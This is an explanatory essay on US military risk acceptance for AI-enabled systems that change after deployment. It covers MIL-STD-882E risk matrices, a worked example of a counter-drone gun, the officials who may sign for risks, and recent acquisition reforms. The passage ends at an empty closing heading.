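# Who may accept the risks of military AI systems that change after deployment

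## What does it mean to accept a risk?

Accepting a risk means that an authorised person makes a recorded decision to go ahead despite a known danger that nobody has managed to remove. Armed forces make such decisions about almost everything they field, including systems built on artificial intelligence (AI). Shanahan, a former head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, wrote in *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems* (2024) that no weapon system is free of risk, with or without AI. The practice is decades older than AI weapons. The US Department of Defense issued its first system safety standard in 1969, and according to a history by the safety specialist Robert Smith, the 1977 revision centred on risk acceptance.

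In an invented example, a gun defends a military base against small attack drones. Radar and a camera detect an approaching object, and a classifier (software trained on many labelled recordings) labels it a drone, bird, aeroplane or helicopter. A soldier sees the label and decides whether to fire. Friendly helicopters also fly in the area. If the classifier labels one of them a drone and the soldier trusts the label, the soldier may fire and kill the crew.

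US programmes would describe this case in the terms of the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard that engineers call MIL-STD-882E. The classifier's tendency to confuse helicopters with drones is a hazard, meaning a condition that could lead to unintended death, injury, damage or loss. Shooting the helicopter down would be a mishap, the harmful event itself. A hazard can exist without a mishap, for example if the classifier mislabels helicopters while the gun is unloaded. Risk combines the severity of the mishap with its probability, and officials use the two to assign a risk level between low and high.

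Only unintended harm counts as a mishap. In *Managing Inherent Risk*, Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a missile battery that protects a civilian area. The harm is unintended if a missile misses and lands on a house, or if debris falls on someone after a successful interception. Engineers should reduce that risk much as they would in a car. Destroying the attacker is the intended effect, which Braun and colleagues leave to military decisions and the law of armed conflict. They put the harm that the attacker would do in a separate category, because people are also exposed to it when the battery stays in its depot, and they concede that this harm is extremely hard to calculate. The US standard now goes slightly beyond accidents. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reported that the department amended it in September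 2023 to include the mitigation of civilian harm. The added definition covers civilian casualties from military operations and does not limit them to unintended ones.

A mitigation is anything that makes a mishap less severe or less probable. Under the US standard, engineers first look for a design that removes the hazard. Replacing the gun with nets over the buildings would do this, if nets stopped enough drones. If engineers can't remove the hazard, they alter the design to reduce the risk, for example by using ammunition that burns out below the height of the helicopter route. Their third choice is a device that interrupts the chain of events, such as a trigger lock that engages when an aircraft's transponder identifies it as friendly. Their fourth is an alarm, and their last is signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Where a mishap could kill, the department advises programmes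 to avoid relying on that last group alone. The soldier who checks each label before firing arguably belongs in that group, which would make a human operator one of the weaker mitigations for a classifier's mistakes under this ranking.

Some risk remains after mitigation, because transponders fail, pilots forget to call ahead, and a tired soldier presses the button. This is called residual risk, though the department dropped the term from the standard in 2012. Rodriguez (2012) explained in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference briefing on the new definitions, that the old concept required acceptance at only one point and encouraged programmes to "close" a hazard and stop looking for further reductions. The department had been stricter since March 2007, requiring acceptance before any exposure of people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard. Demsher (2025) still uses the term "residual risk"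 in *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook*, which tells Air Force test teams that a designated authority must directly accept whatever risk remains after their precautions.

Before soldiers switch the gun on, even for a trial, someone with the authority to accept the risks of its known hazards signs for them. Under the Department of Defense standard, the government then keeps a record of the configuration on which the decision was based, including the gun's exact hardware, software, classifier and settings, for the life of the system. If the risk is serious or high, a representative of the users, at the same level as the signatory, must agree beforehand. If mishaps or field reports later show that a hazard is worse or milder than expected, someone must accept the revised risk. One system may therefore have many acceptances, each for a particular configuration at a particular event, such as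 a test, a demonstration or the first issue to units.

One reason to require a named person to accept a risk is that nothing else determines whether the risk is acceptable. The US standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the proper authority is willing to accept without additional mitigation, so a hazard does not become acceptable just by falling below some figure. Civilian engineers have at least a nominal outside reference. Braun and colleagues cite an international guide, ISO Guide 51, under which tolerable risk depends on the current values of society, though they add that nobody has fully worked out how to turn those values into usable criteria. Military systems rely on a person's judgement instead, and someone has to be responsible for that judgement, especially because the people in danger (here, the helicopter's crew) may have had no say in it. The US Air Force rewrote its test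 safety instruction to ensure that the authority over a test accepts the risk explicitly, which suggests that tacit acceptance had been a concern.

Signing for a risk also gives someone the job of following up. An official may accept a risk permanently, as US officials have done with bird strikes on the V-22 Osprey, a tilting-rotor aircraft, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. Or the official may accept it temporarily, on the understanding that a corrective action (a planned fix with an owner and a date) will follow. For the gun, this might be a better camera by the spring. The date means little if nobody is responsible for meeting it. A Navy report quoted by Defense One (2025) found that V-22 reviews in 2001, 2009 and 2017 had no mechanism for tracking or accountability, which resulted in "minimal execution" of earlier plans. Demsher uses "corrective actions" differently, for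 the steps a crew takes once the hazard has occurred, which are closer to an emergency drill than to a repair.

### Technical and operational risk

An engineer who has tested the gun can say how often its sensor and classifier mistake a helicopter for a drone. This is a technical risk, which comes from the system's design and condition. The base commander, who decides whether to switch the gun on tonight, deals with operational risk, which comes from using the system for a given task at a given time and place.

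Some invented numbers show why the engineer and the commander cannot do each other's part of the risk calculation. Suppose that in tests the classifier labels one helicopter approach in 2,000 as a drone, and that the soldier at the screen fails to catch one such error in ten. Then the gun fires on a friendly aircraft in one approach in 20,000. On a quiet night with four approaches, the chance of this happening is about 1 in 5,000. On a night when helicopters make forty approaches to bring in the wounded, it is about 1 in 500, though the engineer's estimate per approach is the same. The real risk may be higher, because the calculation treats the soldier's errors as unrelated to the classifier's, and fog could cause both. The commander knows things that no engineer could have put in a test report months earlier, such as whether drones attacked yesterday, whether the helicopters could take another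 route, and what a drone would destroy if it got through.

Shanahan describes a similar sequence in American practice. Through design, simulation, testing and limited early deployments, developers work out the limits within which a weapon performs as it should, and they add technical, policy and procedural controls to keep it within them. When considering deployment, commanders and their lawyers weigh what he calls risk to mission and risk to force. Risk to mission is how much the weapon would help the task succeed, or its absence would compromise the task, taking costs into account. Risk to force is whether using the weapon, or leaving it unused, makes harm to American and allied personnel more likely. Both assessments compare using the weapon with not using it, and a classifier's error rate covers only part of what happens when it is used.

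Forces usually give the two powers to different people. Canada's Department of National Defence, for instance, has one authority for the technical airworthiness of military aircraft and another for their operational airworthiness. According to the department's *Frequently asked questions about the Technical Airworthiness Authority*, an engineer who signs a "finding of compliance" certifies that they have examined the design and its supporting evidence and judged that both meet the required standard. The signature does not cover whether a particular flight is worth making.

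The obvious reason to separate technical acceptance from a commander's acceptance is that the people involved know different things. They also make decisions of different scope and can do different things about the risk. A technical acceptance may cover every gun of a type for years, and the people who give it can order a redesign. A commander can't redesign anything before nightfall but can reroute the helicopters, double the watch or leave the gun off. If one person held both powers, the same pressure could also distort both decisions, whether it came from a programme office's wish to get its product into service or a commander's wish to have the gun that night because an attack is expected.

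The line between the two is less clear for a trained component. In a study of software that advises commanders, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. The figure of one in 2,000 applies only to the test conditions. A commander who moves the gun from a desert to a snowbound coast may change the error rate without anyone changing the software. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use such software, and that they prepare their forces to adjust its settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. One such setting on the gun might be the confidence threshold for classifying something as a drone. Lowering that threshold for a dangerous night seems like an operational choice, but it also changes the configuration that an engineer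 tested and an official approved.

How much risk people will tolerate also depends on the situation. Braun and colleagues suspect that a society at peace would barely tolerate an uncommanded missile launch that endangered civilians, but that this might change dramatically if the society felt threatened. An engineer who signs years before the gun reaches a base cannot know whether it will be used in peacetime or under threat.

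### How a learning system changes

The engineer's figure applies to one version of the classifier, and classifiers change. In the simplest case, new types of drone appear, the developer retrains the classifier with recordings of them added to the training data, and the base receives a new version. The developer knows what went into the new version and can test it against the old one before anybody installs it.

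Replacement by a vendor looks the same to the soldier, but here the gun's maker bought the classifier, or access to it, from a vendor that later substitutes a newer model. There is still a distinct new version to test, though the maker may not know what data the vendor used. If the model runs on the vendor's computers, the maker may not choose when it changes either.

If the gun learned in use, it would have no fixed versions, because it would adjust its classifier hour by hour from what its sensors detect and what the soldier does. Two guns that left the factory identical would soon have different classifiers if one were at a base with heavy helicopter traffic and the other at a base with none. An acceptance applies to a specified configuration, and after a week of learning the configuration on file would no longer describe either gun.

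Lethal weapons that learn while in use seem to be very rare, if they exist at all. Shanahan proposes a top tier of "excessive risk" for systems that most states might agree not to use or even develop. He suggests that it could include lethal autonomous weapons that learn while operating and might pick targets unpredictably, with no possibility of human intervention. As of 2024, he knew of no military system in that tier that any force had fielded or was developing. He was unusually well placed to know, but this is one person's knowledge, and it does not cover weapons that keep a human operator or software that only gives advice.

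Retraining and vendor replacement, by contrast, are the ordinary ways to update trained software. They probably account for nearly all the change in systems now in service, although this is an inference from how developers maintain such software, not a count of military updates. The base-defence gun is one example. Its classifier stays fixed until the developer or a supplier sends a new one.

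## How is a hazard given a risk level?

US programmes rate hazards with the method in MIL-STD-882E, the 2012 system safety standard. A team assigns the possible mishap a severity and a probability, then looks up the pair in a matrix to get a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. The level determines who may accept the risk. A Pentagon engineering instruction requires each programme's lead systems engineer to apply this method (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*). None of the changes that Hales lists in the September 2023 amendment affects the rating tables. The standard was still in use in May 2026, when a safety supplement for one of the Air Force's test centres referred to the standard's High level (Department of the Air Force, 2026, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*).

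The full method has eight steps, and a programme may go back and repeat some of them. The programme manager and the contractor write down how they will manage hazards, including how officials will accept them. They look for hazards in the hardware, the software, the operators' tasks and the system's operating environment. They assess the risk of each hazard, list possible mitigations with the reduction they expect from each, and put the chosen ones into effect. Then they check that these mitigations are in place and work. An authorised official accepts the remaining risk, and the programme office watches for new hazards and changed risks until the system's disposal.

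A hazard receives several risk ratings. The initial rating is a baseline that the team doesn't revise. The target rating is the level the programme manager plans to reach through mitigation. The event rating is the level an official accepts for a given configuration and event.

### Severity, probability and the matrix

Severity depends on what the mishap could do to people, property or the environment. The Department of Defense standard sets thresholds for each of these in every severity category, and meeting any one threshold puts a mishap in that category.

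| Severity | People | Monetary loss | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more | Irreversible significant impact |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million | Reversible significant impact |
| 3. Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to under $1 million | Reversible moderate impact |
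| 4. Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Under $100,000 | Minimal impact |

Catastrophic is the highest severity, so a mishap that kills one mechanic and one that kills twelve people in a transport helicopter have the same severity. Their risk levels can differ only if their probabilities differ.

Hazards that still exist are assigned one of five probability levels, which the matrix below combines with the four severity levels. The numbers in the left-hand column are expected mishaps over a stated exposure, such as the life of one item, a number of flight hours or a year of service.

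| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Frequent (0.1 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B. Probable (0.01 to under 0.1) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C. Occasional (0.001 to under 0.01) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D. Remote (0.000001 to under 0.001) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E. Improbable (under 0.000001) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

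Engineers refer to a cell by its number and letter, so 1A is a Catastrophic mishap with a Frequent probability. A sixth probability level, Eliminated, is for hazards that the team has identified and removed. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot justify that level. A hazard that could kill someone therefore stays at Medium or above as long as it exists.

The numerical bands come from an appendix that offers them as an example. The binding part of the standard describes the probability levels in words and adds only that Improbable generally means less than one in a million. Under the standard, representative data are preferable to judgement where they exist. A programme must record any numerical definitions it uses. A service may also approve a tailored matrix if the programme derives it from the standard one. Commanders have their own matrices for operational risk.

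To lower a rating, the team works through the standard's order of preference for mitigations, which runs from removing the hazard to procedures and training. The aim is the lowest acceptable risk within the limits of cost, schedule and performance, so a programme can reject an effective mitigation because it costs too much. The Pentagon plan behind the 2023 amendment called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features that protect civilians, including a planned way to abort after launch.

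### Rating the gun

Suppose that the base-defence gun will serve for ten years, and that friendly helicopters pass it 1,000 times a year. Its classifier labels one pass in 1,000 as a drone, and the soldier at the screen misses one such error in 20. (Both rates differ from those in the earlier example, but together they again give one shooting in 20,000 passes.) Over 10,000 passes, the expected number of shootings is

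10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/20 = 0.5.

A shooting would probably kill the crew, so its severity is Catastrophic. The expected number of shootings over the gun's life is 0.5, which is well inside the Frequent band. Together these ratings give the code 1A, which is a High risk.

The contractor adds the transponder-based trigger lock, a type of interlock. If it stops 99 per cent of these shootings, the expected number over ten years falls to 0.005, or about one chance in 200. This hundredfold reduction moves the code from 1A to 1C, but the risk is still High.

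The base then creates a no-fly corridor in front of the gun, which removes 90 per cent of the friendly passes. The expected number drops to 0.0005, or about one chance in 2,000. That probability is classed as Remote, so the code is 1D and the risk is now Serious.

With the interlock alone, the service's top acquisition official has to sign. With the corridor as well, a programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes, may sign instead. The programme manager could sign only if the risk fell to Medium, which for a fatal mishap means fewer than one expected shooting in a million gun lifetimes. The expected number of shootings would have to fall by a further factor of 500.

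The corridor is a procedure, which puts it in the weakest group of mitigations. The gun also has the interlock, but it is the procedure that allows an official one level lower to sign for the risk. The acquisition officials who benefit from the procedure do not control it. If the base commander reopens the corridor during an emergency, the expected number returns to 0.005 and the rating to High, even though the gun has not changed.

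The risk level also depends on the exposure over which the team states the probability. The bare gun, with no interlock and no corridor, has an expected 0.00005 shootings per pass. If the team states probabilities per pass instead of per lifetime, the bare gun is Remote and its risk only Serious. If the team counts a fleet of 200 guns, each with both safeguards, it gets 0.1 expected shootings, which is Frequent and therefore High. Under the example in the appendix, a programme may make any of these choices as long as it records which one it made. An official who reads "1D" on a form should probably first ask what exposure the probability covers.

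A team without usable data would rate the gun from the verbal descriptions, and could again reach a different answer. For a single item, Occasional means "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item", and Remote means "unlikely, but possible". With the interlock alone, the gun has a one in 200 chance of shooting down a helicopter in its lifetime. Most people would call that unlikely but possible, which makes the probability Remote and the risk Serious, while under the numerical bands the probability is Occasional and the risk is High.

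### Keeping track of the hazard

The ratings go into a hazard tracking system, a database that both the contractor and the government can open. At a minimum, it records each hazard and its mishap, the initial, target and event ratings, the mitigations the team considered and those it selected, the evidence that the selected ones reduced the risk, the hazard's status, and every acceptance of the risk.

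A contract can require a fuller entry, as set out in Task 106, one of the standard's optional tasks. For the gun, this entry would list the software release and hardware version it applies to, the operating mode, and the cause (here, a classifier that confuses two shapes on a radar and camera image). It would also include the method for checking each mitigation, and the person and organisation responsible for action. The acceptance record would include the signatory's title and organisation, the date, and where the signed document is kept. A log would show every later change to the entry.

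Suppose the official accepts the Serious risk for now, with a better camera due by the spring as the corrective action. Task 106's minimum list includes an owner for the fix and a date for the acceptance, but no date for the fix. A programme that wants a deadline has to add one, either by writing an extra field into the contract or by putting the camera in its master schedule. Under another optional task, contractors also report periodically on their progress on recommended mitigations. If the contract names none of these tasks, the binding minimum includes neither an owner nor a deadline. The Navy's experience with the V-22 suggests that programmes don't always fill this gap on their own.

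Before the action can be closed, the standard requires the programme to verify that the mitigation is in place and validate that it works, through analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection, and to record both. For the camera, this would mean inspecting the guns and running a new trial with helicopters to see whether the classifier's errors had fallen as much as the contractor predicted. If they had not, the hazard would not meet its target rating, and the programme would need another fix or another risk acceptance.

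The hazard normally remains after the corrective action. Helicopters will still fly near the gun after the new camera is installed, so the entry stays in the system with its new rating, and the programme office keeps it up to date for as long as the gun is in service. The team could mark the hazard Eliminated only if a change removed it, such as replacing the gun with nets.

### Weaknesses of the matrix

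Risk matrices have had critics for decades. Krisper (2021) lists 24 problems with them in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* and recommends abandoning them. Several of these problems directly affect the US matrix.

The probability bands are wide, and Remote is much wider than the others. It covers three orders of magnitude, as Smith noted in a 2012 briefing on probability ratings. A gun with 0.0009 expected shootings and a gun with 0.000002 are both rated Serious, although the first is 450 times as dangerous. A gun with 0.0011 is rated High, although it is nearly identical to the one with 0.0009. This can distort what a programme spends its money on. The gun's interlock prevented 0.495 expected shootings but did not change the risk level. The corridor, added second, prevented only another 0.0045 but lowered the risk level enough for a less senior official to sign. A programme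 manager who wants an easier approval therefore has more reason to pay for the corridor.

A matrix can even rank two risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats a well-known example about leaking fuel, based on the 1993 edition of the US standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both are Frequent, but each small spill is Negligible and is rated Medium, while the large spill is Marginal or Critical and is rated High. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds over a week. The 2012 matrix gives much the same result, rating the small spills Medium and the large one Serious or High. An alert engineer would treat the small spills as one continuous leak and rate the weekly total, but the matrix includes no step for doing so.

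The leak shows that a risk level can depend heavily on where one hazard ends and the next begins. Clemens (2000), a system safety engineer, warned that an analyst can hide an unacceptable risk by dividing it up. In one of his examples, a vehicle loses a front wheel at speed and crashes, killing someone. An analyst who instead lists the failure of each wheel stud as a separate hazard will find that the remaining studs can carry the load, so every entry looks harmless and the analysis seems more thorough. Dividing the gun's hazard would lower its risk level in the same way. With the interlock but no corridor, the gun has 0.005 expected shootings and a High risk. If six types of helicopter use the base equally, the team could enter six hazards, one per type, with about 0.0008 expected shootings each. All six would be Serious, so the top acquisition official would not need to see any of them.

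This can happen without any dishonesty. Clemens points out that the risks of separate hazards add up, but analysts and managers look at them one at a time. Suppose the gun has twelve unrelated hazards that could each kill someone, each with a probability of 0.0005. Each is rated Serious. Together they amount to 0.006, which would be rated High for a single hazard, yet none of the twelve has that rating. Rating only the total would also be inadequate, because, as Braun and colleagues describe, a system can perform well on average and still behave unacceptably under particular conditions. A gun could have an excellent overall record and still shoot at nearly every helicopter of one type that approaches in fog. An official would need to see both the total and the separate entries.

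The probabilities may also be little better than guesses. Smith's briefing gives an example with good data by the standards of the field. A simulation produced 125 failures in 500,000 runs, a rate of 0.00025. Separate reliability data showed no failures in 577 trials, which at 95 per cent confidence still allows a failure rate of up to about 0.0052. Multiplying the two gives about 1.3 in a million, which is classed as Remote. If the simulation had produced 95 failures instead of 125, the result would have been just under one in a million. For a fatal mishap, that would have lowered the risk from Serious to Medium, and the programme manager could have accepted it.

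Multiplying in this way also assumes that the failures are independent. In the gun's case, helicopters that stray into the closed corridor may often be damaged and taking the shortest way home, and the same damage may have disabled their transponders. If the interlock stops only 90 per cent of shootings on those passes, the expected number rises from 0.0005 back to 0.005, and the risk is High again. *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021), an MIT master's thesis, objects more generally that traditional risk assessment concentrates on components that fail and neglects hazards that exist before any failure. A classifier that mistakes a helicopter for a drone may not have failed in the ordinary sense. The standard does have a separate procedure for software, because failure probabilities for software are so hard to estimate.

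Krisper would replace the matrix with ranges and probability distributions, which would at least make the uncertainty visible. If tests can only show that the gun's classifier errs between once in 300 passes and once in 3,000, the expected number of shootings, even with both safeguards, is between about 0.0017 and 0.00017. That range includes both High and Serious risks, which a single code would not show. A cautious programme could send any such case to the more senior official.

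The Pentagon has considered making numerical analysis compulsory and decided against it. According to Smith, a study sponsored by the Office of the Secretary of Defense found that the requirement would be problematic and could create a false sense of certainty. Smith thought that numerical analysis suited severe hazards and systems with a numerical safety requirement, such as fuzes, while judgement suited simpler or hurried programmes and those with little data. Judgement can be adequate when a hazard is far from a boundary between risk levels. Smith's example was a fleet of 20,000 armoured trucks that had 751 rollovers in about five years, 21 of which killed a total of 32 Americans. He rated the probability Occasional, which means several occurrences across the fleet. Someone else might say that a fatal rollover every three months happens frequently, which would make it Probable, but for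 a fatal mishap both ratings give a risk level of High. Judgement is least reliable in cases like the gun, which is close to a boundary and has a classifier whose error rate is uncertain.

Defenders of the matrix can say that it lets officials compare judgements from very different programmes. This was harder before 2012 because, as Rodriguez pointed out, the previous edition of the standard defined neither severity nor probability. The 2012 edition also adopted codes such as 1A in place of terms that included a risk value from 1 to 20. This avoids one of Krisper's complaints, that people multiply and add ranks as if they were measurements, because people are unlikely to do arithmetic with a number and a letter. When a Pentagon working group looked for a civilian standard to replace MIL-STD-882E, it identified 31 candidates and found only one worth a full evaluation. Hales reports that the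 group rejected that one too, in December 2022, partly because it lacked a mandatory matrix and had weak criteria for hazard tracking. But by October 2024, according to a second briefing by DeLuca and Vega, the group's technical members had listed 62 gaps in the existing standard, and a new edition was one of the options.

The written record is a better argument for the method than comparability, because programmes may choose different exposures, and then the same code can stand for very different risks. A signed entry for the gun would show that an official accepted a Serious risk on the assumption that the interlock stops 99 per cent of shootings and the corridor removes 90 per cent of passes. Anyone with access to the entry can later count the helicopters in the corridor and check whether the 90 per cent figure was right.

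## Who may accept technical risk?

In the United States, the officials who buy a weapon also accept its technical risks. Under the Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (Instruction 5000.88, 2020), the programme manager accepts Low and Medium risks and the programme executive officer accepts Serious ones. High risks go to the component acquisition executive, who runs acquisition for a whole service, or to the Pentagon's acquisition chief. In the Army, an assistant secretary would have to accept the risk of the base-defence gun if the trigger lock were its only safeguard.

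This arrangement saves senior officials' attention for grave hazards. The Air Force does not let programme offices redefine the severity categories because, according to its briefing *ESOH Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (Forbes, 2014), asking the top acquisition official to accept a High risk would not be credible if nobody could die and the possible damage was modest. (ESOH stands for environment, safety and occupational health.)

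### Signing before exposure

Since 2007, the department has required officials to accept a risk before people are exposed to it, because people had died under the older practice. Until then, officials accepted a risk only once all the chosen mitigations were in place, typically just before or just after fielding. Test crews flew aircraft without all the planned precautions, and troops drove vehicles in combat while engineers were still modifying them to reduce a High risk of rollover. Forbes adds that by the time senior managers saw such a risk, they had few options except to accept it.

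Forbes also wanted every acceptance to have a time limit. An acceptance could last for the length of the test, until engineers installed a fix, or for the rest of the system's life if no fix was planned. For the gun, an acceptance that expired in the spring would put some pressure on the programme to deliver the better camera by then.

The user representative must also agree to a Serious or High risk, and so in effect has a veto. If either the representative or the signatory finds the risk unacceptable, the test or fielding should not go ahead until the programme has lowered the risk. Forbes says the representative has this veto because the users, not the people in the acquisition chain, will be exposed to the danger.

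That reasoning doesn't quite fit the gun, because its users are the soldiers who operate it, while the people it might shoot down are in the helicopters. During a trial, the user representative comes from the command responsible for whoever is exposed, which should include the helicopter crews' command. When the gun goes into service, the representative comes from the command that represents users in the requirements process, probably an air-defence command, so the crews may have no say. Forbes suggested that each service in a joint programme should provide a representative, but this would help only if the crews' service was also buying the gun. Civilians near the base have no command to represent them, either during the trial or once the gun is in service.

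The rule is harder to apply to equipment already in use. Suppose field reports show that the trigger lock works less often than the contractor predicted, and the gun's risk rises from Serious to High. Strictly, every unit would have to switch its guns off until the acquisition executive accepted the higher risk. Under the Air Force's 2014 procedure, the programme manager instead had 24 hours to notify the acquisition executive and the user representative. The notice itself created an interim acceptance, typically for several days, unless one of them objected. The manager used those days to warn units and look for quick procedural fixes, then applied for a longer acceptance while engineers worked out a design change and its cost. If the acquisition executive and the user representative would not agree to the longer acceptance, the Air Force had to ground the system. This procedure kept equipment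 in use, but it treated silence as consent for a few days and let a programme manager set the terms for a risk two levels above the manager's own authority.

### New posts since 2025

The 2020 instruction is still in force. *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official list of such instructions, has entries as late as 28 August 2026 and shows no change to this one. (The Department of Defense has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) The three levels of authority are older than the instruction. Forbes quotes the same ones from a November 2013 version.

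Recent reforms have changed the posts, though. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025 introduced portfolio acquisition executives, who each control a group of related systems and have more freedom to move money and relax requirements. *The Pentagon Is Overhauling the Defense Acquisitions Process*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, describes them as an extra layer above the programme executive offices. The Air Force instead renamed its existing programme executive officers, all of whom took the new title on 4 July 2026, according to *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), an AFACPO notice for acquisition staff.

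The instruction assigns acceptance of Serious risks to someone at "program executive officer-level", so an Air Force portfolio executive can presumably accept them without a rule change. If a service keeps both program executive officers and portfolio executives, one above the other, the wording leaves unclear which of them accepts the risk.

The Army has also given its portfolio executives authority over materiel release, a separate decision that confirms equipment is safe, suitable and supportable before soldiers receive it. McCallum (2026), in *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery*, describes the six-month pilot behind this change. The pilot involved 26 programmes, some in a control group. Participants chose the requirements that seemed relevant to their equipment instead of removing items from a long checklist. They also agreed early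 with safety and test staff on what evidence a release would need. One drone programme delivered more than eight months sooner.

McCallum, who leads materiel release for the Army, calls the pilot a clear success that preserved safety. His article gives evidence of speed and lighter paperwork, but no accident or hazard figures. Six months would have been too short to produce useful figures. If each of the 26 programmes had fielded one gun as dangerous as the gun with only a trigger lock, the chance of at least one shooting during the pilot would have been about 0.65 per cent.

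The reform that matters most for the gun is the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), which on 29 June put one manager in charge of most unmanned systems, the software for autonomy and swarms, and weapons against drones. The gun would fall under this manager unless it was already a major acquisition programme, which the memo excludes. On programmes in the portfolio, the manager outranks the Pentagon's acquisition chief. The manager decides when a programme may move to its next stage and when a system is ready for mass production, directs budgets, and sets safety certification standards. The manager can also halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows, but has no authority over how forces use it in operations.

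The memo does not mention the acceptance of hazard risks. On a plain reading, a service's acquisition executive still accepts the gun's High risk, while the portfolio manager decides on its budget and production. The person who accepts the risk might therefore have no control over the money for a fix. This may change, because the memo gives the manager 60 days from appointment to propose clear lines of responsibility and ask for any further powers. The U.S. Navy's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026) announced a separate manager for the Navy's robotic systems on 5 August, to work alongside the Pentagon's.

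Some small drones may have no programme manager. The Department of Defense memo *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) delegated authority over them to training commands and operational forces, so that frontline troops could modify a drone within 24 hours. Fox News' *Hegseth tears up red tape, orders Pentagon to begin drone surge* reported that colonels and captains (presumably Navy captains, who are equal in rank to colonels) could now buy and test drones on their own authority, including 3D-printed prototypes. If a unit prints a drone and alters it the next day, it is unclear who would act as programme manager. The memo describes the troops who make these changes as "assuming the greatest risk", and to that extent they are accepting it for themselves, but their drone could also crash into a neighbouring unit.

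It is too early to judge how the new posts will work. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026, warns that the services' portfolio reforms may miss their goals.

### Independent checks

Some engineers outside the programme can only advise. The Department of Defense instruction requires periodic reviews by independent teams. The service's acquisition executive approves each team's members to prevent the programme office from influencing the review, though a small programme may draw its team from within its own organisation. The team reports critical problems directly to the acquisition executive and recommends corrections. It cannot stop the programme, but the programme manager must correct the problems to the executive's satisfaction. Major programmes also have independent technical risk assessments, which largely examine whether the technology is mature enough. Officials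 deciding on a programme's next stage must take the results "under advisement", so they can proceed despite an unfavourable assessment.

A technical authority has more power. This is an engineer or office that owns a technical standard, such as one for fuzes or flight controls, and judges whether a design meets it. The Navy gives senior engineers formal warrants for this work, and a programme manager is supposed to choose among the options they consider technically acceptable. The manager still decides on cost and schedule but can't overrule their judgment that a design is unsound. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, investigators recommended that NASA create an independent authority of this kind, with control over technical requirements and all waivers to them.

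The new portfolio manager for unmanned systems combines these roles. Under the Department of War memo, the manager is both the main technical authority for policy and regulations on unmanned systems and the official who approves each programme's progress. One office can therefore write the safety standard and decide whether to buy the system that has to meet it. An executive board chaired by the deputy secretary gives the manager direction and recommendations, but several of its members are also responsible for getting equipment to the forces. However, a manager who can halt fielding could respond to a danger faster than a review team that has to persuade someone else to act.

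Airworthiness authorities judge whether an aircraft is safe to fly in a given configuration, and they can keep it on the ground by withholding approval. The gun doesn't need this approval, but an armed drone would.

Weapon safety boards examine hazards such as explosives, fuzes and unintended firing, and their members do not work for the programme. They generally issue findings and recommendations. A programme that wants to proceed with a serious finding unresolved usually has to persuade a more senior official to accept the risk. A board can therefore cause a long delay without making the final decision, though the services' rules differ. The Pentagon has a separate instruction, issued in August 2023, for joint reviews of weapons and lasers.

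### The authorisation to operate

Cyber risk has a separate approval process. An intruder who got into the gun's computer could disable the trigger lock or replace the classifier. Before units may use the gun's software, a senior person called an authorising official reviews its security plan, the test results for its protections, and a list of unfixed weaknesses. If the remaining risk seems tolerable, the official grants an authorisation to operate, often with conditions and an expiry date. Otherwise, the official can refuse, and the gun stays off even if everyone in the acquisition chain has signed.

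An authorising official accepts different risks from those covered by the safety acceptance. The official considers whether an attacker could steal or alter data or shut the system down, and may never learn how many helicopters fly past the base. The person who accepts the safety risk assumes that the trigger lock receives genuine transponder signals, and may know little about how easily someone could fake them. A good security measure can also undermine the safety case. For example, a patch that fixes a security weakness might slow the computer that runs the classifier, so that the label reaches the soldier a second late. The authorising official would see an improvement, but the safety acceptance would still refer to the configuration before the patch.

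The gun's approvals could therefore look like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | Can they stop the gun? |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of a safety risk | Acquisition official for that risk level | Yes |
| Agreement to a Serious or High risk | User representative | Yes |
| Independent technical review | Engineers from outside the programme | No |
| Weapon safety review | Service or joint board | It can delay the gun, but a senior official may overrule it |
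| Authorisation to operate | Authorising official | Yes |
| Army materiel release | Portfolio acquisition executive | Yes |
| Fielding | Portfolio manager for unmanned systems | Yes, as far as the law allows |

The base's network would need its own authorisation, and so would a vendor's computers if the classifier ran on them. A gun that could select and fire at targets without the soldier might also need the Pentagon's senior review. The people who sign these approvals work in different organisations under rules from different offices, and they could all sign without meeting. For example, the Pentagon's research and engineering office is responsible for the instructions on system safety and weapon reviews, while the acquisition and sustainment office is responsible for those on airworthiness and on cybersecurity in acquisition programmes.

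The programme manager probably comes closest to seeing the whole set. A major programme has to maintain a document that gives the status of its hazards and lists the outside safety reviews, approvals and certifications the programme needs. But that document covers safety, health and the environment, and its required contents would not show that a security patch had undermined an assumption about the trigger lock.

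### Should the buyers hold this power?

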